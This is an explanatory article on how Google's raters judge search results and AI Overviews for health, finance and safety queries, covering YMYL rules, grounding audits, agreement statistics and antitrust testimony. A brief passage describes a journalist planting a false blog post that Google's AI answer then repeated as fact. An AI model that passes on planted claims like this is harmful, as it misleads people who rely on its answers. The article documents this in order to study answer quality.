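# Rating search results and AI-written answers to health, finance and safety questions

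## What raters judge, and how their ratings are tested

Search quality rating means paying people, called raters, to judge a search engine's results according to written instructions. A rater receives a query and one or more results, looks into each page and who is behind it, and picks a grade from a scale. Search companies keep changing their ranking systems, and their engineers need to know whether each change improved the results. Clicks are limited evidence of this because they only show which result people chose, and someone who chose a bad page about chest pain may never find out that it was bad.

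The grades do not directly decide where a particular page ranks. Google says people could never regularly grade each of hundreds of billions of constantly changing pages, so it uses ratings in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. In a side-by-side test Google describes, a rater compares the results of the current search engine with those of a proposed version. Google works with raters from outside the company and has reported 719,326 search quality tests. According to an antitrust-case document quoted by Hobo Web, a blog about search marketing, rater scores are also part of the data behind a ranking model.

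Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the handbook for raters, require them to represent the people of their own locale. That is a reasonable way to find out whether a result suits ordinary users, but judging whether medical advice is right is a different task. The difference matters most for health, money and safety, the topics where Google sets its strictest standards for pages.

### From a list of pages to a written answer

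When someone types "when should I go to the emergency room?" into the older kind of search engine, it returns a ranked list of results, perhaps a hospital's advice page, a national health service page, a magazine article and a forum thread. The person decides which to open, may or may not notice who wrote them, and draws a conclusion. A rater can judge the same results one at a time.

Today that person will often first see a generated answer, which is text an AI model writes in reply to the query. Google calls its version the AI Overview and places it above the ordinary results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. They got an AI Overview for 13.7% of all queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 72.6% of those beginning with "when".

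A Google guide for website owners explains how the model produces such an answer. The model generates a set of related queries and runs them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. For the emergency query, these might include "urgent care or emergency room" and "chest pain when to call an ambulance". Google's ranking systems fetch pages for these queries from its index. The model then writes a single text from information in those pages, and Google shows links to pages meant to support it. The general name for this method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model uses fetched documents as well as its training.

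Ratings of the search results don't fully cover the AI-written answer, even though Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* describes the information in these answers as "backed up by top web results". Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query, so a rater who graded that entire page would still miss many of the sources. An answer can also be wrong even when it links to a good source. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, which reprints a 2026 New York Times report, gives an example. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organization's website, which listed him as an inductee, but the generated text said there was no record of his induction.

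So it matters what exactly a rater has to judge. For the emergency query there are at least five possibilities.

| Object of judgement | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Page | Does this hospital page give sound advice on when to come in? |
| Publisher | Is this hospital a reliable source of medical information? |
| Whole answer | Would someone who read only this text know when to go? |
| Single claim | Is it true that a suddenly drooping face is an emergency? |
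| Claim with its citation | Does the linked page support that statement? |

A claim here is a single statement that can be true or false. Xu and colleagues had an AI model split each AI Overview into one-fact statements, replace pronouns with names so that every statement could stand alone, and drop headings and repeats. The median answer yielded 12 claims. Two human annotators checked 100 answers and found that 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty. They also found 273 facts that the model had missed, and facts missed at this stage are never rated.

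An AI-written answer is also less stable than a web page. Google may write a new one each time it receives the same query, even seconds later, and one version can be accurate and the next inaccurate. A rating therefore applies only to the version the rater saw.

### Grounded, true and complete

A claim is grounded if the page cited for it supports it, even if the claim is false. A true claim is ungrounded if the cited page doesn't support it.

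Suppose the answer to the emergency query includes the sentence "Go at once if one side of your face suddenly droops," with a link to a hospital page that covers only parking and visiting hours. The claim is true, since a drooping face is a common sign of stroke, but it is ungrounded because the cited page doesn't support it. Now suppose the answer repeats a blog post's claim that a drooping face is harmless if it clears up within an hour, and links to the post. This claim is fully grounded, but it is false and dangerous because symptoms that pass quickly can be the warning of a larger stroke.

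The second kind of failure is easy to produce on purpose. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota that never took place. According to the Miami Herald reprint, a day later Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his victory. Anyone checking that claim against its source would have had to pass it.

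Accuracy and grounding can change in opposite directions. At the request of the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions built by OpenAI, and repeated them after Google upgraded its model. Correct answers rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, but the share of correct answers whose links did not completely support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. As a result, the proportion of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because Google objected that the test contains errors and does not resemble what people really search for, and Oumi's checker was itself an AI system that can make mistakes. Still, an audit of accuracy alone would have shown the upgrade to be an improvement, even though grounding got worse.

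Answers to health questions show a similar gap. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, scored AI Overviews against criteria written by physicians and separately measured how many of their cited statements had support. The two measures had almost no correlation (0.01) across nearly 3,000 answers. In one example, a parent asks whether to call a doctor after a child has bumped their head. The AI Overview includes an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained. This shows that the instruction is ungrounded, but not whether it is good advice.

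Even grounding has more than one definition. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page cited anywhere in the answer, while Agnoli and colleagues accepted only the pages cited for that claim, which is a stricter test. The labels also differ. Many audits record a yes or no, but Xu and colleagues used five categories.

- *Clear*: a cited page supports the claim explicitly (84.6% of 98,020 claims).
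- *Vague*: the pages support it only in broader terms (4.4%).
- *Ambiguous*: the cited pages conflict with one another (1.4%).
- *Incorrect*: a cited page contradicts it (2.7%). One AI Overview had the Artemis II spacecraft orbiting the Moon, while its source described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- *Omitted*: no cited page addresses it (7.0%). An example was the claim that Coachella tickets were on sale through the ticket seller AXS.

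The last three add up to the 11% of claims that the study counts as unsupported. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers did not collect the text of social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them, the figure would drop to about 5.3%. Neither figure is an error rate for Google's answers, since unsupported claims may be true and cited pages may support a hoax.

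"Omitted" in that scheme means that the sources lack something the answer contains. Harm by omission occurs when the answer lacks something the reader needed, and no check of individual claims will find it. For example, an answer to the emergency query might list chest pain, heavy bleeding and trouble breathing, all correct and well cited, but leave out stroke. A woman whose face has begun to droop might then stay at home because her symptom isn't on the list.

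ARY News' *Google removes AI Overviews for liver tests following report on misleading data* (2026) describes a similar case. In January 2026, the Guardian found that AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A person with an abnormal result could have mistaken it for a healthy one. Google appears to have removed the feature for some of these queries. Besides this omission, the investigation found incorrect guidance, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*.

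To catch an omission, a rater needs to know beforehand what a good answer would contain. A rubric provides this as a list of criteria, often with points, for marking an answer. When Agnoli and colleagues marked AI Overviews against physicians' rubrics, 89% of the accuracy points lost were for missing content and 11% were for stated errors. Answer length explains some of the missing content, because the physicians had written their criteria for slightly longer answers. Even so, a rater who checked only the claims in each answer would have found very little of what the physicians thought was wrong.

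### Agreement is not correctness

A rating's usefulness depends on its reliability and validity. A rating is reliable if another rater, given the same item and instructions, would give the same grade. Researchers usually test this by having several people judge the same items independently and measuring inter-rater agreement. A rating is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, such as accuracy or risk of harm.

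High reliability does not guarantee validity, because raters can agree with each other and all be wrong. For example, ten raters without medical training might all accept an answer saying that indigestion-like chest pain can wait until morning, even though a heart attack can feel like indigestion. Adding more raters without medical training would not correct the error.

To test whether ratings are valid, researchers need to compare them with a reference answer, an expert's judgement or, best of all, a record of what happened to people who followed the advice. Such records barely exist for AI-generated answers. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health guidance causes harm, no record of it exists outside the platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. In practice,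 researchers mostly compare ratings with other people's judgements.

### Measuring agreement when errors are rare

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same grade. It makes raters look more consistent than they are when one grade is much more common than the other, as "safe" should be for answers to medical questions.

Say two raters read the same 100 answers. Each marks 90 safe and 10 unsafe, and they agree on 88. But raters who handed out those same totals at random would both choose "safe" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and both choose "unsafe" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They would agree 82% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa takes this chance agreement out:

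kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The result is so low because the raters mostly disagreed about which answers were unsafe. With those totals, they must both have marked 84 answers safe and 4 unsafe, and split on the other 12, so they agreed on 4 of the 16 answers that at least one of them thought unsafe.

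Agnoli and colleagues compared an automated page scorer with human coders on whether health pages present themselves as a supplement to seeing a doctor, not a replacement. The two agreed on 86% of pages, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26. Nearly all the pages had such wording, so chance agreement was already about 81%.

The mix of items can also raise kappa. Xu and colleagues had two annotators check 100 of their support labels and reported a kappa of 0.94. They had drawn 20 claims from each of the five categories, which keeps chance agreement down to roughly 0.2, so their kappa corresponds to about 95% raw agreement. In a random draw, where about 85% of claims are Clear, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of around 0.82. An even sample was sensible for testing the rare labels, but kappas from differently built samples are not directly comparable.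 Terms such as "substantial" for kappas of 0.61 to 0.80 are only conventions.

Macro-F1 is another measure that keeps rare errors visible, and it is common where an AI model applies a rubric in place of a human rater. For each label, F1 combines the share of items given that label that deserved it with the share of items deserving it that the grader found. Macro-F1 is the plain average across labels, so "unsafe" counts as much as "safe" even when few answers are unsafe. If the first rater above serves as the reference, the second scores 0.93 on "safe" and 0.40 on "unsafe", for a macro-F1 of 0.67. A grader that marked everything safe would match the reference on 90 answers out of 100 but have a macro-F1 of only 0.47. The same pair of raters therefore gets 88%, 0.33 or 0.67, depending on the measure.

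To assess any rating scheme, readers need to know what is rated, who rates it, how closely the raters agree, and what the ratings are checked against. In the study by Xu and colleagues, an AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, rated each claim together with its cited pages. The two annotators who checked the model's labels agreed almost completely with each other, and after they settled their differences, the model matched them on 98 of 100. They checked the labels against the text of the cited pages, so the labels are good evidence about grounding. Under those rules, Germain's hot-dog championship would count as Clear.

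## Google's standards for pages on health, money and safety

Google holds pages on some topics to a stricter standard than others, so a page about chest pain has to meet a higher standard than one about washing jeans. In the September 2025 edition of its guidelines, Google uses the label "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) for topics where content could significantly affect people's health, financial stability or safety, or the welfare of society (Google, 2025).

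### How a topic qualifies as YMYL

Google treats some topics as dangerous in themselves, such as self-harm, crime and violent extremism. Others become dangerous when the content is wrong. Google's examples of these include the symptoms of a heart attack, how to invest money, what to do in an earthquake and who can vote. The harm can fall on someone other than the reader, such as a child whose parent follows bad advice.

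Raters consider four categories of harm. *Health or Safety* includes mental and emotional health and online safety. *Financial Security* means damage to people's ability to support themselves and their families. *Government, Civics & Society* includes elections and trust in public institutions, and *Other* covers any other harm.

Google treats YMYL as a spectrum and expects many or most topics to fall outside it. It gives contrasting examples to show roughly where the boundaries are.

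| Clearly YMYL | Possibly YMYL | Unlikely to be YMYL |
|---|---|---|
| When to go to the emergency room | How often to replace a toothbrush | How often to wash jeans |
| Tsunami evacuation routes | Weather forecast | Music award winners |
| Buying prescription drugs | Review of a type of car | Buying pencils |
| The "tide pod challenge", a stunt that has killed people | A hot sauce challenge | A music video |

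A topic is YMYL only if the danger comes from the topic itself. An online pencil shop that infects visitors' computers would deserve a very low rating, but pencils would still not be a YMYL topic.

Google gives raters two tests for doubtful cases. A topic is probably YMYL if a careful person would seek out experts or highly trusted sources to prevent harm, and if even minor inaccuracies could do damage. It probably isn't if most people would be content to ask their friends about it casually. The emergency room example easily meets the first test. The toothbrush example falls in the middle because people do chat about such things, and a slightly imperfect suggestion is unlikely to hurt anyone.

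The answer to the question about friends depends on people's habits, which don't always match the risk. A car is a big purchase, yet Google puts car reviews in the middle column partly because people ask friends and family about cars. Plenty of people also ask friends which shares to buy or whether they can combine two painkillers, though a careful person would want an expert for both. Google doesn't explain which question takes priority when the answers conflict, so two sensible raters could classify the same topic differently.

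### How raters grade a page

In a Page Quality task, the rater gets a web address and a form for recording observations, but no query. The rater then sets a slider to Lowest, Low, Medium, High or Highest, or to one of the four half-steps between them.

The rater first works out the page's purpose. Google doesn't rate pages that teach above pages that sell or joke, but a page with a harmful purpose, or one that hides its true purpose, gets the Lowest rating. One of Google's examples is an article for parents about switching babies from breast milk to whole milk. The site presents itself as a parenting resource, but its terms of use describe the articles as proofs of concept for AI enthusiasts, not intended for the general public.

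**Harm.** Google also rates a page Lowest if it could harm people in one of the ways Google lists. For health pages, the main test is whether the advice contradicts well-established expert consensus and could cause serious harm or keep someone from life-saving treatment. Harm counts even if only the most vulnerable readers could reasonably suffer it. Government and university websites are not exempt.

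If the page passes both checks, the rater spends a few minutes on its main content, the part that serves the page's purpose, such as the article, video or calculator. Google wants raters to consider the effort, originality and talent or skill behind it. Informational pages must also be accurate, and YMYL pages must agree with expert consensus where there is one. Mild inaccuracies point to a Low rating, and harmful ones to Lowest. *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google added effort, originality, talent or skill, and accuracy to its public advice for website owners in October 2026.

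In every Page Quality task, raters research the website's reputation among independent sources, and the author's if that is someone else. Google suggests searches that leave out the site's own pages, such as [ibm -site:ibm.com]. Reputation depends on the subject, so a site's fame for funny videos doesn't count in favor of its financial advice. On Your Money or Your Life (YMYL) topics, raters judge reputation by the opinions of experts in the field, and a recommendation from a professional society is strong evidence. If nobody has written about a small site, that counts neither for nor against it, but the rater should look harder at everything else.

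**E-E-A-T** stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Experience means that the author has used or lived through the thing in question. Expertise is knowledge or skill, and authoritativeness means being a go-to source, as a government's passport office is for passport renewal. Raters use these three to help judge trust, which Google defines as how accurate, honest, safe and reliable the page is. The other three can't make up for a lack of trust, so a scammer has low E-E-A-T even if skilled and experienced.

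The rater has to combine all of this into one grade, and Google's rules leave considerable room for judgment. A single Low attribute is enough for a Low rating, and neither a good reputation nor the type of website can make up for a lack of suitable E-E-A-T. But Google also describes a kind of Medium page with some signs of High quality and one sign of Low. Raters could therefore use the rules to justify either Low or Medium for a well-researched article with a mildly exaggerated title.

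### How raters grade usefulness

The Needs Met rating measures how well a result serves the person who searched. According to Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), an overview for the public, the rater first uses the query and, if relevant, the person's location to infer what they wanted. Someone in Anaheim, California, who types "batman" almost certainly wants the superhero, so a page about the Turkish city of Batman completely fails to meet their need.

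The rater then chooses from five grades:

- *Fully Meets* is only for queries with a clear intent to find one specific result, and only for that result.
- *Highly Meets* is for a very helpful result.
- *Moderately Meets* is for a helpful one.
- *Slightly Meets* is for a less helpful result, or for a helpful answer to an unlikely reading of the query.
- *Fails to Meet* is for a result that is useless to all or almost all users.

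A page's Page Quality rating doesn't depend on the query, but its Needs Met rating does. An excellent page about flu symptoms is still excellent when it appears for "flu shot near me", but it should rate poorly on Needs Met because it doesn't help the person find a shot. The two ratings overlap when a query seeks information, because Google tells raters to consider accuracy and trustworthiness under Needs Met as well. An untrustworthy health page should therefore be rated lower on both scales, even if it answers the exact question.

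### A medical page and an investment page

Google's handbook rates an example page about how long the flu lasts as Low solely because there is no evidence that the author has medical expertise. The topic is YMYL because flu puts many people in hospital and kills some of them. The page's purpose is harmless, and Google's explanation doesn't mention anything dangerous in it or say whether it gives the right number of days.

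To rate Needs Met, the rater needs a query, such as "how long does the flu last". If the page answers that near the top, many people would leave satisfied, and it might earn Highly Meets on fit alone. The doubts about the author should lower the rating, perhaps to Moderately or Slightly Meets, but the rater decides how far. If the query were "flu shot near me", the same page would probably get Fails to Meet, and its Page Quality would still be Low.

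The investment page offers advice on picking a quality stock. Its purpose is again acceptable, and it contains nothing like Google's example of a harmful financial claim, that lottery tickets are a guaranteed way to save for retirement. But almost anyone could have written its tips, such as to "look at key statistics" and find companies with rising revenue. Google finds no evidence of financial expertise and rates the page Low. No single page is the right one for the query "how to pick a stock", so this page can't be rated Fully Meets. It is on topic but thin, which suggests Slightly Meets. It would fail for someone who wanted today's price of Apple shares.

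A rater can see that this advice is empty without knowing anything about finance. A detailed, confident article arguing that retirees should put all their savings into one promising company would be harder to judge and far more dangerous.

Google's reasons for grading similar pages show how much weight the author and the publisher carry.

| Page | Page Quality | Google's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
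| Seasonal flu reference page | Highest | Authoritative medical website with an excellent reputation |
| How long the flu lasts | Low | No evidence of medical expertise |
| How to cure stomach flu | Lowest | Poorly written, inconsistent with standard medical guidance, no medical expertise |
| How to pick a quality stock | Low | Superficial, no evidence of financial expertise |
| How to avoid paying debt | Lowest | Advice inconsistent with expert consensus, prominent links that suggest a scam |

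Google faults the two Lowest pages for the substance of their advice. For the two flu pages above them, its stated reasons concern who is behind the page. The reference page may well be accurate in every detail, but Google doesn't give accuracy as the reason for the page's grade.

### When experience is enough

Not every page on a YMYL topic needs a professional author. Google accepts first-hand experience as a basis for high E-E-A-T if the content is trustworthy, safe and consistent with expert consensus. For example, someone who has just started treatment for liver cancer may want to hear from others who are going through it.

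People can share their own experience of these topics, but information and advice should come from experts. A woman can explain how she arranged her pillows to sleep in late pregnancy, liver cancer patients can describe how they cope, and customers can review a retirement savings service they have used. Anyone can make a funny video about how miserable it is to fill in a tax form. Expertise is needed to explain which sleeping pills are safe during pregnancy, the treatment options for liver cancer and the life expectancy under each, how much to save for retirement and what to invest in, and how to fill in a tax form.

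These examples are easy because each page does only one thing, whereas real discussions wander. In a thread about coping with chemotherapy, one person may say that ginger tea settled her stomach, and the next that he skipped two doses because of nausea and felt much better. He is describing his own experience, but a frightened reader could easily take it as advice. Google's requirement that such content be safe covers this case, but the rater still has to notice the comment, recognize the danger and decide how much one bad post should count against an otherwise kind and useful thread.

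### Ordinary users judging expert advice

Raters may need medical knowledge to notice that danger, but Google does not require it. In the January 2025 edition of its guidelines, Google says a successful Page Quality rater needs experience using the web as an ordinary user in their locale, in-depth knowledge of the guidelines, and practice. Raters must know the local language and culture well, and they must keep their personal opinions, religious beliefs and political views out of their ratings.

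Google put the number of raters at about 16,000 in November 2023, with roughly 7,000 in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in the Asia-Pacific region and 1,000 in Latin America. Raters have to pass a test, but it covers only the guidelines.

Google tells raters to research important claims as far as the time for the task allows, and to look for expert consensus when they are unsure. But an attentive person could catch most of the factual errors in its Low and Lowest examples with a quick search or none at all. For example, a list of the world's tallest mountains leaves out Everest, and an article about praying mantises calls them "praying mollies" and denies that poisonous snakes exist. The errors in an article on nuclear power are harder to catch. Its author introduced them while paraphrasing a science article, but a rater can compare it with the original.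 For subtler medical or financial claims, a rater mostly has to infer accuracy from the publisher's reputation and what other trusted sources say.

There is a good case for having raters rely on reputation and expert bodies rather than their own expertise. Raters together speak more than 80 languages and carry out millions of sample searches, on every subject people search for. Recruiting doctors, accountants and lawyers to do this would be slow and very expensive. A rater without medical training who relied on personal judgement about drug doses would probably do worse than one who deferred to a professional society. Checking a site's reputation also reveals problems that the page conceals. One of Google's examples is a normal-looking shop for children's jungle gyms, where only outside reviews and a news report revealed that customers had paid and received nothing.

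Reputation is a stand-in for accuracy, and it can make a page seem more or less accurate than it is. Google's example of a good reputation is the Cleveland Clinic. Wikipedia describes it as one of the top four hospitals in the United States, news articles confirm this, and Google concludes that users can trust the medical information on its website. That is reasonable, but a hospital's reputation can't show that a particular page is right. Suppose a respected hospital has forgotten to take down an old page telling parents to make a child vomit after swallowing poison, which doctors no longer advise. Under Google's rules the page deserves a Lowest rating, whoever published it. A rater who didn't know the advice was outdated, and saw no reason to check, could easily rate it High.

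A page can also get a low rating when its advice is correct. Google gives its Lowest rating to a page about dry socket, a painful complication of having a tooth pulled, because the site doesn't say who runs it or who wrote the article. Google's explanation doesn't mention any errors in the dental advice. Distrusting anonymous medical pages is reasonable, but a low rating given for this reason is not evidence that the advice is false.

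Raters who check only a site's name will also miss pages that exploit someone else's reputation. Google warns raters about companies that buy the abandoned web address of a medical charity and use it to sell medical products. In another example, a supplement maker paid to publish what looked like an independent review of its own product on a news website.

Google tells raters to research reputation with Google searches, so some of the evidence they use to judge the search engine comes from the search engine itself. If Google ranks a misleading article about a clinic too highly, a rater researching that clinic is likely to see it.

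A high Page Quality rating is therefore better evidence that people have good reason to trust a page than that its statements are true. The rating is valuable for choosing among millions of pages, but it is a weaker basis for deciding whether a particular sentence about a drug is safe to act on.

### How the guidelines developed

The public first saw the guidelines through leaks. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) dates the leaks to 2008, 2011 and 2012, and Search Engine Roundtable reports that the 2011 version was 125 pages long.

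| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Google publishes a 43-page abridgement of the 161-page handbook |
| November 2015 | First full official release, 160 pages, rewritten for mobile search |
| July 2018 | Rewrite builds much of the quality guidance around E-A-T, the forerunner of E-E-A-T |
| July 2022 | New definition of YMYL, based on the risk of significant harm |
| December 2022 | Experience becomes the second E in E-E-A-T |
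| November 2023 | Simpler definitions for the Needs Met grades |
| March 2024 | Significant factual inaccuracies become a sign of an untrustworthy page |
| January 2025 | More on spam, first definition of generative AI, 181 pages |
| September 2025 | Revised YMYL definitions, examples for rating AI Overviews, 182 pages |

Accounts differ on whether E-A-T first appeared in the handbook in 2013 or 2014, but the 2018 rewrite made it far more prominent. A few weeks later, a Google ranking update sharply changed the positions of health and medical sites. The timing alone doesn't show that the new wording had anything to do with the update, though it gave website owners an obvious reason to connect the two.

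The 2022 rewrite matters most for its new definition of "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) pages. The earlier edition defined them by broad categories such as news, finance, shopping and health (Search Engine Land, 2022), so a pencil shop and an online pharmacy both fell under shopping. Under the new test, buying prescription drugs is clearly YMYL, but buying pencils isn't.

The rater's role has changed less. The May 2019 edition of Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* has a section headed "Raters Must Represent the User". By January 2025, the heading referred to people in the rater's locale instead, which puts more emphasis on language and culture.

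The January 2025 edition added the warnings about borrowed reputations, along with rules against mass-produced pages of little value. One example of such a page is an article on cancer that opens with a language model's disclaimer about its knowledge cutoff and breaks off mid-sentence. Using AI to write a page doesn't by itself determine the page's grade.

The September 2025 changes were smaller. Google renamed the "Society" category "Government, Civics & Society" and explicitly mentioned elections in its definition, although the January edition had already listed who can vote among its YMYL examples. Google called the changes a "minor update", according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. Rijo still listed this edition as current in October 2026, and no newer one appears to have come out by early December.

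The wording of the guidelines is well documented, and Google's change logs summarize what changed in each edition. Google has also said that it makes some changes in response to problems it has found in Search. But it doesn't appear to have published who writes the guidelines, how the writers choose their examples, or whether they tried out the two YMYL questions on raters to see if the answers agreed. The contents of the raters' test and the time allowed for each task are also unclear.

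It is also unclear whether doctors review the medical examples, though one error suggests that they don't check every line. Google explains why a page about curing stomach flu is YMYL by citing the many hospitalizations and deaths that flu causes each year, in the same words it uses for the page on how long the flu lasts. But stomach flu is a gut infection, not influenza.

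## How Google checks its ratings: the antitrust trial record

Google publishes its instructions to raters but says much less about what it does with their grades. Most of the detail comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case in which the Justice Department and a group of states accused the company of illegally protecting its monopoly in search. The two sides disagreed about how much the quality of Google's results depended on its enormous store of click data, so their lawyers had to ask how Google can tell whether its results are good. The case wasn't about health or financial advice.

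Pandu Nayak, the Google vice president in charge of ranking, testified as a witness for Google on October 18, 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023), Google's most important measure of quality was the information satisfaction score, or IS, which it computed from raters' grades. Nayak described the system as it worked before generated answers became a standard part of Search.

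### From single grades to one score

Google starts with a sample of the queries people type. Raters grade the results for relevance and reliability. Google combines the grades into a score for each query, then combines those scores into one number from 0 to 100. It keeps a separate page quality score and sets yearly goals for both.

One version of the score counts the top five positions on the results page, including both special boxes and ordinary links. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023) gives their weights as 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2. Oard, an expert on search systems, testified for the government.

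To see how this works, suppose the five results for "chest pain when to call an ambulance" have grades of 80, 60, 60, 40 and 20, from top to bottom. These grades are made up, and the calculation assumes a plain weighted average:

(80 × 1 + 60 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.33 + 40 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.2) / 2.28 ≈ 63

If a ranking change swaps the first and last results, the score for this query falls to about 42, even though every page keeps its grade.

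Across a whole set of queries, the score moves much less. When Google's lawyer asked how much a point mattered, Nayak said that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point, which he considered a significant loss. The drop is probably so small because many queries have nothing to do with Wikipedia, and for others a decent page would take its place.

The overall score is therefore a poor way to detect rare but dangerous results. In a set of 15,000 equally weighted queries, the 21-point drop for the chest pain query would lower the overall score by 0.0014 points. A hundred drops of that size would lower it by 0.14, well under a third of the Wikipedia loss. Nayak said in a deposition, quoted by Oard, that Google's engineers look at individual low-scoring queries to find out what went wrong. But they will find a dangerous page this way only if the raters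 noticed it was bad.

A sample of rated queries can also miss a problem almost entirely. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* describes an example from a Google presentation, in which pages with "dvm" (doctor of veterinary medicine) in the title ranked too low for queries beginning with "dr". Google's set of 15,000 queries contained a couple of relevant examples, while its click data contained about a million. An uncommon question about a drug interaction might not appear in the rated set at all.

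### How Google reuses old ratings

Nayak explained the 15,000-query example during cross-examination (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Raters first grade the results that Google returns for the whole set. To test an idea for improving the ranking, an engineer runs the same queries through the changed system. If the change only reorders the pages, Google can compute a new score from the existing grades. If new pages appear, raters grade only those.

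Because these tests need so little new work from raters, Google can run hundreds of thousands of them a year. A chart shown at the trial included yearly totals of 616,386 and about 757,000. Nayak said these were individual experiments and that raters did not regrade the entire set for each one. The 719,326 search quality tests in Google's public count are presumably of the same kind.

Reusing a grade makes sense as long as the page and the facts stay the same. Nayak mentioned, in another context, that CNN's home page changes every 15 minutes, while an old blog post may never change. Medical advice can also change while a health page stays the same. A page about vaccine boosters that deserved a high grade in 2021 might have been out of date by 2023. It isn't clear when Google discards an old grade.

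### Side-by-side tests and live experiments

Raters have to give new ratings for every side-by-side comparison of old and new results, so these tests are slower and Google runs fewer of them. Google publicly reports 124,942 side-by-side tests and 16,871 live experiments.

Live experiments use real searchers. In the type Nayak described, Google mixes results from the old and new systems into one list, then uses people's clicks to decide which system did better. According to a 2016 Google slide reproduced by Search Engine Land, live experiments measured "long clicks", where the person stays on the page for a while after clicking, and accounted for each result's position.

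Google can use several methods to make one decision. Its ranking system Navboost stores data on which results people clicked, and in 2017 Google considered keeping 13 months of that data instead of 18. The launch document listed an evaluation on random traffic, a side-by-side test and a live experiment. Google found no meaningful loss of quality and made the change, which left it with less data to process.

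Nayak said Google pays raters, even though billions of searches supply clicks for free, mainly because of clickbait. A headline promising that one fruit dissolves tumors will attract many clicks, and a search engine that ranked pages by clicks alone would move that page up. He said that when Google improves page quality, the results of its live experiments tend to be slightly worse, because people still look for the clickbait that Google has moved down.

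Individual clicks are also hard to interpret. In slides released during the case, Google (2023) suggests that when someone clicks on three results, all three are probably bad, since a person who has to try three pages probably had a hard question. Google's *Ranking for Research*, a 2018 presentation for its researchers, calls the connection between people's behavior and the quality of results "tenuous" and says it takes a lot of traffic to draw conclusions.

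The government's expert argued that Google's click data was more valuable than Google admitted. But in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) for November 15, he also agrees that rater tests and live experiments complement each other, because each can reveal things the other misses.

### What Google checked the score against

Nayak said Google long took it "almost as an article of faith" that a higher score meant a more helpful search engine. Google eventually tested this by comparing changes in the score with changes in how much people used Search. It reasoned that people who find Search helpful will come back more often and use it for more things.

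Usage rose and fell with the score. The relationship was roughly linear within the range Google tested, though its data scientists warned that it might differ for larger changes. Nayak found it remarkable that people responded to improvements they couldn't have consciously noticed. Google's lawyers had the size of the effect redacted from the public record.

On cross-examination, Nayak conceded that a system with a high score might not be better for actual users. He said some people might be dissatisfied with a particular change, but in practice the score appeared overall to be "well correlated with helpfulness to users at large."

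This is decent evidence that raters' grades capture something ordinary searchers care about, but much weaker evidence that the results are accurate. A man who reads that his chest pain is only indigestion may be relieved and use Google again the next day. If he has a heart attack a month later, his search history may not connect it to the page. Usage is an especially poor check for health queries, where the quality of the page matters most and where, if Nayak's general observation holds, improving it may reduce clicks.

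The closest thing to a health-specific test in Nayak's testimony dates from April 2020, shortly after the first COVID shutdowns. Ben Gomes, then the head of Search, made query sets and side-by-side tests for important COVID queries his top priority. Nayak replied that his team had compared Google with Microsoft's Bing on a good set of queries. He wrote that Google had done very well overall and that the team was studying the cases it had lost. The comparison was sensible in an emergency, but winning it doesn't show that the advice was medically right, since both search engines could have returned the same bad page.

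Nayak described no comparable test for financial queries. Google doesn't appear to have published how often its raters agree with each other, either overall or on health and money. It also doesn't appear to have published a comparison of their grades with the judgment of doctors or financial experts.

To compare two versions of its search engine, Google may not need individual raters to agree closely. If one rater is too generous and another too strict, their errors will largely cancel out over thousands of queries, but errors that most raters share will remain.

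### Where raters go wrong

Google employees had noticed some of the errors that raters share. Oard quotes a warning in the 2018 presentation that raters "may not understand technical queries". The presentation also says they can't accurately judge how popular anything is. A 2021 document adds that raters sometimes undervalue fresh results when the query calls for them, because they don't pay enough attention to how recent a result is or don't know when the person was searching.

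These quotations come from an expert hired to challenge Google's case. The public copy of the 2018 presentation leaves out the slides with the first two lines, so readers can't see the surrounding text or how common Google thought the problems were. But Nayak confirmed in open court a similar passage from a 2019 presentation, which said that a user may have "hours to years of experience" with a topic while raters get a few minutes to grasp it. He agreed that raters and users have different context.

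Each of these weaknesses could matter for a health query. Someone who has had type 1 diabetes for twenty years needs a precise answer when they search for how to adjust an insulin pump before a long run. A rater who has never seen an insulin pump may prefer a friendly page about exercise and diabetes that gives no usable instructions. If the manufacturer recalled the pump yesterday, a rater who doesn't know may grade a well-written older page above the recall notice.

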